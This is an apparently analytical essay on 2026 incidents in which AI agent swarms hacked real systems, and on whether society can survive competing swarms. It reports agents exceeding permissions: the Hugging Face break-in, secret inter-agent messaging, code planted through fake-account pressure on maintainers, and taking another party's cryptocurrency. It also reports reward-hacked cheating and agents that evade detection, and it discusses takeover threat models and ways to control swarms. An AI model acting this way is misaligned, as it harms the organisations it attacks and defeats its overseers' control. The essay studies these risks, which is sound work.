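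By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls "misaligned agent activity". That count may overstate the harm because, as Novaknown points out, OpenAI can send a notice even when it doesn't know whether the data its agents reached was already public. According to Axios, two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

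### Smaller cases and "Black October"

So many cyber incidents came to light in October 2026 that security experts called the month "Black October". *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026) describes several, which are so different that it makes little sense to count them together.

The most troubling of the smaller cases came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 couldn't solve a hacking challenge within the rules. It tried to get malicious code into an unrelated open-source project, then used fake accounts to press the maintainers to accept it. The attack failed only because the maintainers refused, and the institute said that nobody was harmed. The institute has since made a simple change, running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls.

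The Georgia case was less serious than it first appeared. While working on a statistics project for Anthropic, a Claude model collected vote totals from a Georgia state website without being asked. Anthropic first said that the model had got around a paywall. The next day, Georgia's secretary of state's office said that Anthropic had confirmed the model had not done so, and that the data came from a public site. The model never reached individual voters' records, so nothing needed to be repaired beyond correcting the first account.

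In the wallet case, an agent at OpenAI took cryptocurrency from a wallet it didn't own to pay the fees for finishing a coding task. The coins came from a test network and were worth almost nothing. Taking them was still a bad sign, and the agent might have done the same with real coins.

The biggest story of October was a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers using AI models found the flaws, together called php2shell, which had been in PHP for a decade. As of 21 October, the US cybersecurity agency had seen no one exploiting them. By 26 October it had added them to its list of flaws under active attack, and it gave civilian federal agencies until the 29th to fix their systems. Flaws this widespread could cause a correlated failure far larger than anything in the other incidents, and attackers needed at most a few days to start using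 them.

Ordinary criminals were using swarms too. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a hacker who used a freely available tool called Cairn to set agents on more than 1,200 online shops in four countries. The agents attacked more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker John Deere. A successful break-in took about 23 hours and cost the hacker about $50, so a hundred would have cost about $5,000.

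The known harm in that case is modest. Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes household appliances, said the site involved held no sensitive data, and the engine maker Cummins was still investigating. These companies have reputations to protect, and none mentioned a cost in its statement. Another hacker using Cairn stole credit card details.

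### Whether the agents "went rogue"

People who have studied the Hugging Face attack disagree about whether the agents "went rogue" or OpenAI simply failed to secure them. The answer affects how far the case supports larger fears, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that a swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, sees a new kind of collective behaviour and expects that more capable agents will increasingly invent their own ways to communicate, which will help them band together and could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals. Seetharaman and Satter quote Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge researcher, who suspects that the greatest danger may be "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI" rather than one superintelligence.

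Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, disagrees, saying in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" under extremely lax security. He thinks they communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the attack negligence.

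Much of what OpenAI found supports Misra. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for this sort of cheating, and the company believes the unauthorised messages grew out of exercises in which agents were allowed to work together. OpenAI wasn't running these tests with the monitoring it used on many of its other systems. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. When OpenAI later tested the agents with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

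But it goes too far to say the agents did "exactly what they were trained to do", because some read the message board, recognised that the others were hacking a real company, and declined to join in. Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission, but carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. It might have stopped without that message. Clark is still right that some of the misbehaviour came from contact between agents, so testing each agent alone would have missed it. Bariach and Law had warned of this when they described unruly swarms.

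The two readings are compatible. OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The security reading is more hopeful, since developers know how to build better test environments and OpenAI has started to. It offers less hope about people outside those companies, such as the hacker with the $50 break-ins, who has no interest in ChatGPT's safeguards. Premise 2 doesn't depend on which reading is right, because the attack did damage whether or not the agents "went rogue", but Premise 6 does. If negligence caused the attack, calling it a hazard could hide a fault that somebody should answer for, and at least one security expert already wants criminal charges when a company's AI hacks.

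### Little sign of rival swarms

The scenario is about many swarms with competing objectives, and the incidents of 2026 mostly look different:

| Incident | Whose agents | Competing objectives between agents | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's | Minor, among OpenAI's own agents | Data and credentials exposed, servers rebuilt |
| DseWiki | OpenAI's | No sign | Thousands of junk edits |
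| Wikidata outage | Unknown scrapers, perhaps including OpenAI's | Possible, over server capacity | Nearly four days of poor service |
| UK test | The institute's, on an Anthropic model | No sign | None, after the maintainers refused |
| Georgia data | Anthropic's | No sign | None |
| Crypto wallet | OpenAI's | No sign | Almost none |
| Cairn hacker | One criminal's | No sign | More than 100 companies attacked |

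None of the seven incidents was clearly a clash between rival swarms, though the Hugging Face attack and the Wikidata outage each resembled one in some way.

OpenAI's agents interfered with each other at Hugging Face. One complained on the message board that another group's constant updates were blocking its queue and that the group had ignored requests to pause. Some agents took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. Agents from a single developer can therefore develop competing objectives, even when they start on the same test. This conflict was easy to end, however, because one company could shut down both groups.

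A system built on language models helped Hugging Face to spot the break-in, and OpenAI credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping it. In this case, two organisations' agents had opposed goals, much like the attacker and defender in the SIPRI essay. But there is no sign that they escalated, and the defending agents reduced the damage.

The Wikidata outage is the closest real case to the example of the hundred swarms and their mapping service. Several scrapers seem to have overloaded a free service they all needed, and the operator responded in the usual way, by limiting requests. If the scrapers belonged to different companies, the outage is good evidence for premise 2. But nobody has established who owned them or how many were AI agents, and a few badly written conventional programs could have caused the same outage.

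This is weak support for premise 2, but it isn't strong evidence against it. Journalists and researchers found these cases largely because they were looking for misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. A clash between two companies' purchasing agents would probably look to each company like a run of bad prices or a supplier's outage, and neither would have much reason to announce it. Rival swarms have also had few chances to clash so far, if Reid and colleagues are right that businesses rarely connect their agents deliberately. Still, if such clashes were already stopping payment systems or hospitals, somebody would have noticed the damage, even without knowing the cause.

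Finding the cause was the slow part in several of these cases. Hugging Face caught the intrusion within days, but on 16 July it still didn't know whose agents were responsible or which model they ran on. Wikimedia took five months to find a possible link between OpenAI's agents and the May outage, and the link is still unconfirmed. In both cases, investigators were trying to identify one developer's agents. That would be much harder with fifty swarms active on the same service, most of them harmless.

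The record looks better for premise 3, since every victim seems to have recovered or had nothing to recover from. But seven recoveries are too few to rule out a high risk. If each incident independently had a 35% chance of being unrecoverable, seven recoveries in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. Even a hundred in a row would happen about as often with a 3% risk, and in the earlier calculation a 1% risk was enough to make a hundred recoveries unlikely. The Hugging Face agents were also only trying to get a better test score and had no particular reason to destroy anything, so their attack is weak evidence about recovery from a swarm that does.

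## Whether competing swarms can be avoided, and whether they would stay in balance

Premise 1, that many rival swarms will operate with no one in control, is still a forecast, because rival swarms have rarely clashed so far. If it is true, premise 3 matters a lot, because people who can't get rid of competing swarms will have to recover from the damage they do.

### Why many swarms are likely

Many organisations can build capable AI, and few of them want to stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He is Anthropic's chief executive, so he isn't neutral. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race while it prepared to sell shares to the public. Karpf also argues that nothing about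 AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

Regulators have much less control over models that people have already downloaded. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has seen a number of malicious users run into Claude's safeguards and switch to open models. In CFG's "Decentralised mayhem" scenario, a fictional developer tries to release a strong model safely by withholding the software that turns it into an agent and making its safeguards hard to remove. Volunteers write their own agent software, and researchers break the safeguards within months. Governments ban the publication of such large models in 2028, but uncensored copies are already circulating by then. The scenario is fictional, but nobody can recall a real model once people have downloaded it either. Small swarms are also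 cheap to run, as the $50 tutorial and the $50 break-ins showed.

The best reason to doubt premise 1 is that AI now helps to build AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before, so a developer whose models speed up its own research could get far ahead of its rivals. But to prevent competition between swarms, it would need a large enough lead to control everyone else's swarms, which is much harder than outselling its rivals. Those rivals could still run swarms, because researchers change jobs, methods leak, and last year's models keep working. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) imagines a benevolent laboratory that sells its AI so cheaply that nobody builds another, and considers this highly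 improbable.

### Proposals to prevent them

Davenport wants to outlaw large swarms because people can't follow what they do. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might be exchanging messages, while 10,000 agents form about 50 million. Davenport cites a Google DeepMind paper that draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. On that account, ease of monitoring matters most. The DeepMind researchers hope agents will monitor each other, but Davenport thinks people have to do the monitoring.

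A ban on large swarms would be useful against accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but it would be difficult to write. OpenAI meant most of those 1,200 agents to work separately, so on paper they were not a swarm. A law that covered every large set of agents that might find a way to communicate would cover most big companies' computer systems. The ban would also do little about competing objectives. If a thousand deployers each ran nine agents, all would be within Davenport's limit, but 9,000 agents would still be competing. The mapping service shared by a hundred swarms fails at the same load regardless of how many agents each company runs.

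Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), researchers at Hugging Face, would limit autonomy instead of numbers. They argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people rises as users give up control. A limit on autonomy suits small deployers better than a limit on numbers, since even one agent that can spend money or delete records can do real harm. But companies that remove human checks will often be faster and cheaper than those that keep them, so a voluntary limit probably wouldn't last.

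*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, targets the models themselves. It would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would also cover systems that someone could easily modify to reach human level. Advanced development would pause until a new federal agency had set rules and a review process. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

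Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is right, the agency would have to withdraw models that huge numbers of people rely on, including copies on private machines. If it is wrong, current models would stay in use, and they can already run the swarms of 2026. Either way, the bill would do more to prevent a single overwhelming system than to prevent many competing ones.

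### What enforcement would need

Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than they can count agents, because one program can play fifty roles in turn. A swarm of 10,000 agents needs many expensive chips, which sit in buildings, draw electricity and have to be paid for by someone. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that this gives defenders "a clear leash" that they never had on older networks of hijacked computers. A company that sells access to its model can also watch for suspicious activity and cut it off. An attacker who uses an open model avoids that monitoring but still has to pay for computing.

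Inspectors would also have to work inside the companies that develop the models. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work there with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Amodei says Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators. Evaluators like these at OpenAI might well have noticed its agents leaving each other messages in May. But evaluators inside a developer wouldn't see what a deployer does with a finished model, so someone else would have to watch the cloud companies' customers.

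Enforcement would have to cross borders too, or a banned swarm could move to another country. The Sanders-Casar bill would make international agreements and export controls official US policy. The United States has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which is useful but falls far short of inspection. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, went further in early 2025, suggesting that industrial AI chips should stop working unless international bodies renewed their permission every week. In an emergency, the world could then switch off most of its AI computing power for a year or two.

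These measures could work against giant swarms if the main chip-buying countries agreed to them, but the measures would not stop a hobbyist or a criminal with a few agents and a downloaded model. So Premise 1 is likely to be true of small swarms whatever governments do, but governments still have a choice about the largest ones.

### Rivals as checks on one another

If many swarms do operate, defending premise 3 requires some reason to think that none of them will do irreparable damage. One hopeful answer is that rivals will restrain each other. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argued for this in a 2023 *Wired* article, *Give Every AI a Soul*. Free societies restrain powerful people by setting them against other powerful people, as when someone facing a clever lawyer hires another. Brin wants to do the same with AI. He would also give AI systems registered identities, so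 that they have reputations to lose and can earn rewards for exposing each other's misconduct.

The engineer Eric Drexler reached a similar conclusion in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected advanced AI to consist of many specialised services. One might design a circuit while another looked for faults in it, and neither would have long-term plans of its own. He argued that people could prevent such services from conspiring by building them differently from one another, keeping their tasks narrow and limiting their communication.

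Buterin's 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* adds that Switzerland's mountains helped small self-governing communities survive beside larger powers by making the land easier to defend than to attack. Buterin wants to speed up inventions that would make defense easier elsewhere too, such as secure software and systems that clean indoor air to slow epidemics.

Together these ideas make a reasonable argument. A swarm that starts seizing servers or money gets in the way of other swarms, whose deployers have the motive and means to resist. Axios expects swarms of defending agents to appear in response to attacking ones, and Hugging Face's agents already did some defending in July. But Drexler's services don't look much like the agents of 2026, most of which rely on general-purpose models. OpenAI's agents also built their own message board even though they weren't supposed to communicate.

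A balance of power prevents domination better than it prevents damage. The great powers of eighteenth-century Europe stopped any one of them from ruling the continent, but they fought repeated wars to do so. Even if Brin is right, rivalry between swarms is a better reason to expect that none will take over than that society will recover from every fight.

### Attack may be cheaper than defence

Rivals can't restrain each other if attacking is much easier than defending. A defender has to close every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Better AI helps both sides, and it isn't obvious which it helps more.

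Suppose a program has ten serious flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability p, and the defender independently finds and fixes each one with the same probability. The chance that the attacker knows at least one unfixed flaw is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

If both sides are poor at finding flaws and p is 2%, the attacker has a way in about 18% of the time. This rises to 94% when p is 50%, then falls to 9% when both sides are excellent and p is 99%. Equal progress on both sides therefore greatly increases the attacker's chances before reducing them. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), and it gives some support to the view that AI will eventually favour defenders.

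The 9% figure applies only to users who install every fix in time. An organisation that installs 80% of the fixes in time is exposed about 90% of the time, even with p at 99%. Defence therefore depends on installing fixes as well as finding flaws, and many organisations are bad at installing them. The Associated Press reports that smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software and build defences. When attackers began using the php2shell flaws within days in October, the US government could give its own agencies a three-day deadline, but it had no such power over organisations such as village clinics.

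Agents could install fixes automatically, which may be the most useful thing defending swarms can do. But attackers would have a strong reason to target an agent with permission to change the software of thousands of hospitals. New software also brings new flaws, so there is no fixed number to repair. Defenders can be at a far greater disadvantage outside computing. One group can release a biological virus, while protecting everyone from it takes vaccines, clean air and cooperation from millions of people.

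AI will probably favour attackers for some years and well-run defenders in the long run. Premise 3 has to hold during those first years too.

### Amodei's forecast for the internet

In September 2026 Amodei gave a much more alarming version of this worry. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one party's control), and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He reasoned from the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents did little economic harm. In his view, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have been catastrophic, and capabilities are growing fast.

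Many security specialists disagreed. Greg Notch, technology chief at the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that nobody had shown how it would get from concept to reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify told Sabin that taking over the internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it has so many different networks and technologies. Sabin adds that OpenAI had switched off the agents' safety filters for the test that led to the attack.

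John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that he would worry more if there were evidence that these models could copy themselves to other systems. He considers that unrealistic for now, because the best models need massive data centres to run and few places could host them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from new technology, thinks an agent could get round this by renting computing power. Its developer then couldn't switch off the hardware it was running on, and whoever was paying might not know it was there.

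Thickstun's argument works against a model that copies itself everywhere, but a botnet doesn't need a model on every device. One model in one data centre could direct simple malicious programs on millions of ordinary devices. Devices that can't run a language model can still cause disruption. In 2016 the Mirai botnet of hijacked cameras and routers made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many Americans for parts of a day. Lee's leash is a better objection, because if somebody could find the controlling model, cutting it off would leave the botnet without direction.

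Amodei's forecast also combines two separate claims. Control of the entire internet by September 2027 seems very unlikely. The claim of enormous damage matters more for premise 3, and it is easier to believe because an attacker can do that much damage without controlling very much. In 2024 a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, though by Microsoft's count it affected only 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers.

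### Swarms may bargain with each other at human expense

Rivals sometimes keep the balance among themselves by taking from a third party instead of fighting, as Russia, Prussia and Austria did when each took a piece of Poland in 1772. Competing swarms could likewise find it easier to divide up what belongs to people than to restrain each other.

They could do this without conspiring, as the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations seem to have done. Baronchelli describes an experiment in which language-model agents also learned to charge above the competitive price, and small, seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how far prices rose. In Baronchelli's own experiment, agents were rewarded for choosing the same name as their partner. The group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent had shown that preference individually, so inspecting the agents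 one by one would not have revealed it.

People without agents may do worst. Baronchelli also cites a study in which AI assistants chose between comparable products or academic papers. The assistants favoured descriptions written by language models over those written by people, and did so more than human judges. People could lose sales and jobs because of such a preference, even if nobody meant to exclude them.

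Cartels are usually considered unstable because each member gains by breaking the agreement. Competition authorities exploit this by letting off the first company that confesses, and Brin's rewards for informers would work in a similar way. But when prices rise because algorithms have adapted to one another, there is no agreement to confess to. Authorities would have to monitor the results instead, by comparing profit margins before and after companies adopt agents.

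Having many swarms offers better protection against collusion. In the experiments by Willis and colleagues, cooperation mostly collapsed in groups of 64. Such a collapse would harm a shared electricity reserve, but it might also make collusion harder to sustain. Collusion is much more plausible among three or four dominant swarms than among hundreds. If bargaining between swarms is the main concern, a ban that left only a few large companies able to run them could make matters worse.

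### Selection may favour ruthless systems

Hendrycks argues that competition will gradually fill the world with selfish AI, regardless of what most developers intend. Natural selection requires a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. AI agents fit this description because companies adapt them to different tasks and copy the ones that do well. An agent told "never break the law" has fewer options than one told only to avoid getting caught breaking it. Even if the second agent rarely breaks the law, it does better when breaking the law helps, so customers buy more copies of it.

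Given enough time, even a small growth advantage can shift the balance between ruthless and careful agents. Suppose 1% of agents are ruthless and their share grows 5% faster per generation than that of careful agents. Ruthless agents would make up half the population after about 94 generations, which is nearly eight years if companies replace their agents monthly and less than two if they replace them weekly. Hendrycks points out that AI generations could eventually take minutes.

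By the same arithmetic, the remedy could be modest. Ruthless agents lose their advantage if the authorities find and shut down about one in twenty of them each generation, and they become steadily rarer if the rate is one in ten. This is why Bariach and Law want as much investment in the rules and incentives around agents as in the agents themselves.

People also do much of the selecting. They turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that behaved well, and companies don't want to buy an agent that might empty their bank accounts. But buyers can only select for what they see, and an agent that breaks rules without getting caught looks like an obedient one with better results. Selection will therefore favour safe agents where misconduct is easy to detect and ruthless ones where it isn't. Hendrycks's conclusion is too strong as a general forecast, but it is quite plausible for work that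 nobody checks.

### People may lose influence without a dramatic event

Even a stable balance among swarms could go badly for humans. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that automate one department after another, including management. The automated companies trade mostly with each other and grow quickly. People eventually realise that this economy no longer serves them, but by then they depend on it too much to stop it. Although no single system seizes power, the economy slowly uses up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

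*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a more general version of the argument. It argues that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI does the work, they have less reason to serve people. People's losses of economic and political influence also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can lobby a government that no longer needs those workers' taxes.

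Critics reply that people would still own the companies, elect the governments, and have capable agents of their own to warn them when their interests were in danger. Norway's history gives this reply some support. Norway was already a well-functioning democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its government kept answering to voters even though it depended less on taxing their work. Many states that found oil before they had strong institutions did much worse. This suggests that people can keep their influence if they secure it before their work loses its value.

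The idea of the warning agent is less convincing. People in Anthropic's week-long market didn't notice when they had the weaker agent. As Baronchelli points out, they couldn't compare their deal with the one a stronger agent would have struck. An agent could warn them, but a developer that sells both models has little reason to make it do so.

Gradual loss of influence doesn't contradict premise 3, but it means a record of successful recoveries isn't enough to show that coexistence is going well. It also weakens premise 3 over time, because recovery requires people with the authority to switch systems off and the skill to manage without them.

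### Conditions for survivable coexistence

Damage from competing swarms is likely to stay intermittent and survivable only while several conditions hold. Each has a sign that outsiders could look for:

| Condition | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Someone can find any large swarm and switch it off | Agents run on computing power that no identifiable person rents or owns |
| Most organisations install fixes before attackers use the flaws | The time from disclosure to attack shrinks faster than the time to install a fix |
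| No party is stronger than its main rivals combined | One developer's lead keeps growing from one model to the next |
| Rivals don't all depend on the same model or supplier | Competing companies' agents fail on the same day |
| Careful deployers can stay in business | Companies remove human checks and win customers from those that keep them |
| People can still do essential work without agents | Hospitals or banks can no longer get through a day's outage by hand |

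The conditions partly conflict. Having many developers makes it harder for one party to dominate, but also makes it harder to find and switch off every dangerous swarm. Concentrating AI in a few companies has the opposite effects, and it increases the risk that one flaw will stop everybody. A government can't maximise all six conditions, so it would do better to make sure none fails completely.

These conditions also can't guarantee premise 3, which requires the chance of irreversible loss to stay tiny over a very large number of disruptions. They do explain why damage might stay limited, and a government could measure most of them. The time from disclosure to attack is probably the easiest to track, and for php2shell it was already only days. The most urgent sign would be an agent that rents computers and pays for them with money it has earned or stolen. A single confirmed case would undermine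 much of what Thickstun and Lee find reassuring, even if the agent did no damage.

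## How far AI disruptions resemble natural disasters

If coexisting swarms keep causing survivable damage, obvious methods to consider include those societies already use against storms and earthquakes. Premise 5 depends on how many of these methods would also work for swarms. The comparison also matters for premise 6, because no one can be sued for causing a natural earthquake.

### From faulty devices to agents

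In the *Harvard Business Review*, Gangu (2018) argued that companies and governments could learn from natural disasters how to limit the damage from AI. Gangu had in mind connected devices, from refrigerators to industrial robots, that might one day fail together around the world. Gangu recommended that companies identify their riskiest devices, add spare systems, set up a warning system like those for tsunamis, and be able to run things by hand. Gangu also urged insurers to press for public relief like that given to flood victims, and governments and international bodies to share data on failures, as the Red Cross and the World Bank do for disasters.

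Gangu also argued that contingency plans "must go beyond a natural disaster playbook", partly because the cause of a large device failure would be much harder to find and correct. No company could recover alone, since the problem might lie with a supplier or a customer. Gangu mentioned only briefly that devices might come to "set and follow their own objectives", which is the starting point for the scenario of competing swarms.

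Later writers moved from devices to AI in general. In 2023, York University's *We need to prepare for the public safety hazards* asked emergency managers to add AI to the hazards they plan for. Maharaj (2025), in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, a talk by an AI researcher trained in ecology, treated AI disasters as something to expect. In 2016, Maharaj might have said that people could avoid all of them, but by 2025 that hope sounded "charmingly naive". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separated minor AI events from serious ones at the level of economic damage that US agencies use to define a national-level event.

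By 2026, the idea of preparing for AI disruptions as we do for natural disasters was common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises governments and companies to expect some incidents even with safeguards in place. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) calls for a civil defence that covers both natural disasters and crippling cyberattacks. In *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, Norman (2026) recommends that households make cheap preparations that don't depend on guessing exactly what will happen, but admits that these won't help much in the most catastrophic cases.

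All these writers had very little experience to draw on. Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025), in *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*, put AI-caused disasters in a separate category from natural, human-caused and technological ones, but found no widely publicised example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on disasters to argue for building resilience, but calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

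### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers separate the hazard from two other things that determine how much harm it does. Exposure is the people, services and property that a hazard can reach. Vulnerability is how badly they suffer when it reaches them. Writers on AI often blur such terms, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) complains that they use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. In its simplest form, the analysis is a multiplication:

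expected loss = chance of the hazard × what it can reach × share of that which is lost

Suppose an earthquake strikes midway between two cities of 500,000 people and shakes both equally hard. In the first city, engineers designed the buildings to sway, and 0.01% of residents die, or 50 people. In the second, builders used concrete without steel, and 4% die, or 20,000 people. The hazard and the exposure are the same, but the difference in vulnerability makes the second city's death toll 400 times as high. If such an earthquake comes once a century, the expected loss is half a death a year in the first city and 200 in the second. The second city can't prevent the earthquake, but it could halve its expected loss by moving half its people away, or reduce it far more by reinforcing its buildings.

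Real cities can differ even more. In January 2010 an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 near Port-au-Prince, Haiti, killed more than 222,000 people, most of them in concrete and cinder-block buildings with little or no reinforcing steel. That September, one of magnitude 7.1 near Christchurch, New Zealand, killed nobody directly. Christchurch was also lucky that its earthquake was further away and came before dawn, when the streets were empty. A weaker but closer earthquake killed 185 people there the following February.

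The same analysis applies to the mapping service that a hundred delivery swarms share. For example, the ambulances of two towns might also use it, and the swarms might overload it for three hours on a Friday night.

| | Earthquake | Mapping outage | Who could reduce it in the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The shaking | Swarms that send too many requests | Their developers and deployers, and the service's operator |
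| Exposure | People in the area that shakes | Everyone who uses the service, including the ambulances | The operator, by reserving capacity for emergencies |
| Vulnerability | Buildings that collapse | Crews who can't find an address without the service | The ambulance services, by storing maps in the vehicles |

If one town's ambulances carry stored maps and the other's don't, the first town's crews lose perhaps a minute per call, while the second town's crews have to ask for directions. The same division applies to the Wikidata outage, in which heavy scrapers were the hazard, researchers and programmers were exposed, and the abandoned database software made the service vulnerable.

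But the three factors are less independent for AI than for earthquakes. A town that builds on a flood plain raises its exposure but doesn't change how much it rains. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* points out that companies increase society's exposure by spreading their agents widely, and its vulnerability when customers come to depend on them. Companies can also add to the hazard. For example, an ambulance service that replaces its dispatchers with agents adds to the hazard by sending the mapping service more requests, to its exposure by relying on that service for more of its work, and to its vulnerability by losing the people who knew the streets. If each factor rises by half, the expected loss is multiplied by 1.5³, or about 3.4.

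Measuring all this for a whole country is difficult. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed tracking a society's vulnerability along with its capacity to cope with a shock and to adapt over the longer term. For cyber risks, they suggest indicators such as reliance on digital services, the supply of security professionals, and how readily organisations install fixes. They tried the method on Australia and found several things to improve, but without a baseline they couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough. Engineers can test a model building on a shaking table, but nobody has an equivalent test for a country's banks and hospitals. Premise 5 therefore still lacks good evidence about how much protection a given amount of preparation provides.

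### Disasters are never simply natural

The harm a natural disaster does depends partly on how people live, so the comparison can hold even though storms are natural and AI agents are not. In their 1976 *Nature* article *Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters*, Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner observed that large disasters had become more frequent over the previous fifty years, although no change in geology or climate could explain the rise. They concluded that people had become more vulnerable, especially in poor countries, and that planners should treat this vulnerability as the real cause of disasters. Rousseau had similarly suggested in 1756 that the Lisbon earthquake would have killed fewer people if the city had been less crowded.

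Many people who work on disasters now avoid the phrase "natural disaster". PreventionWeb's *Stop writing about Natural Disasters* argues that it wrongly suggests nobody can reduce the risk. Sapiens' *Natural Disasters Are Less Natural Than You Think* notes that poor people often settle on land that is certain to flood because they can't afford anything else. PreventionWeb's *Why "natural" disasters aren't all that natural* argues that politicians blame nature for failures of development.

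*Enhancing Disaster Resilience by Reducing Stress-Associated Health Impacts* uses a classification that keeps the older view that no one causes a natural disaster. This is more or less true of the wind in a hurricane, but people did cause the levee failures that let most of the water into New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

If O'Keefe, Westgate and Wisner are right, the comparison with AI becomes stronger, because disaster management has always dealt with harm that people helped to cause. AI disruptions don't fall outside it merely because people build the agents. The comparison also doesn't excuse a deployer who gave an agent careless permissions, just as an earthquake doesn't excuse a contractor whose school collapsed because he saved money on steel.

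However, copying the argument too closely is risky. O'Keefe, Westgate and Wisner looked for human choices in vulnerability because no one causes an earthquake. Someone who did the same after an AI disruption would ask, fairly, why the hospital had no paper records, but would forget to ask who sent the swarm, even though the hospital didn't create the hazard.

### What fails and what survives

**People make AI hazards and can change them.** A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, and a deployer can take away an agent's permission to spend money, so it would be a mistake to treat the hazard as fixed, as earthquake planners do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the study of industrial and organisational disasters to AI, argues that it is better to design a system without dangerous points than to manage them, and that AI research pays too little attention to this. Newport, in *Has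 AI Gone Rogue?*, calls it "spectacularly negligent" to give an agent hacking tools and let it run unwatched for days. Newport adds that companies could build AI in other ways, as with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This is probably too optimistic, because AlphaFold does one job and customers want agents that do many.

Preparation is still worthwhile, because withdrawal is expensive and doesn't reach models already downloaded. Maharaj also doubts that anyone will use an off switch unless people have a working backup, because the losses would be too great. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes a similar point about shutting down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system. The shutdown itself does harm, so leaders are more likely to order it if society can get through it. A hospital's paper records therefore help during the disruption and also make it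 easier for someone to end it.

AI agents adapt to defences and can look for the weakest one, whereas a storm can't. Suppose one of a hundred water companies has forgotten to install a fix. A storm that hit one of them at random would have a 1% chance of hitting that company, but agents that can try all hundred will find it every time. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* observes that most AI risks involve an adversary, unlike accidents or the weather, and recommends learning from cybersecurity.

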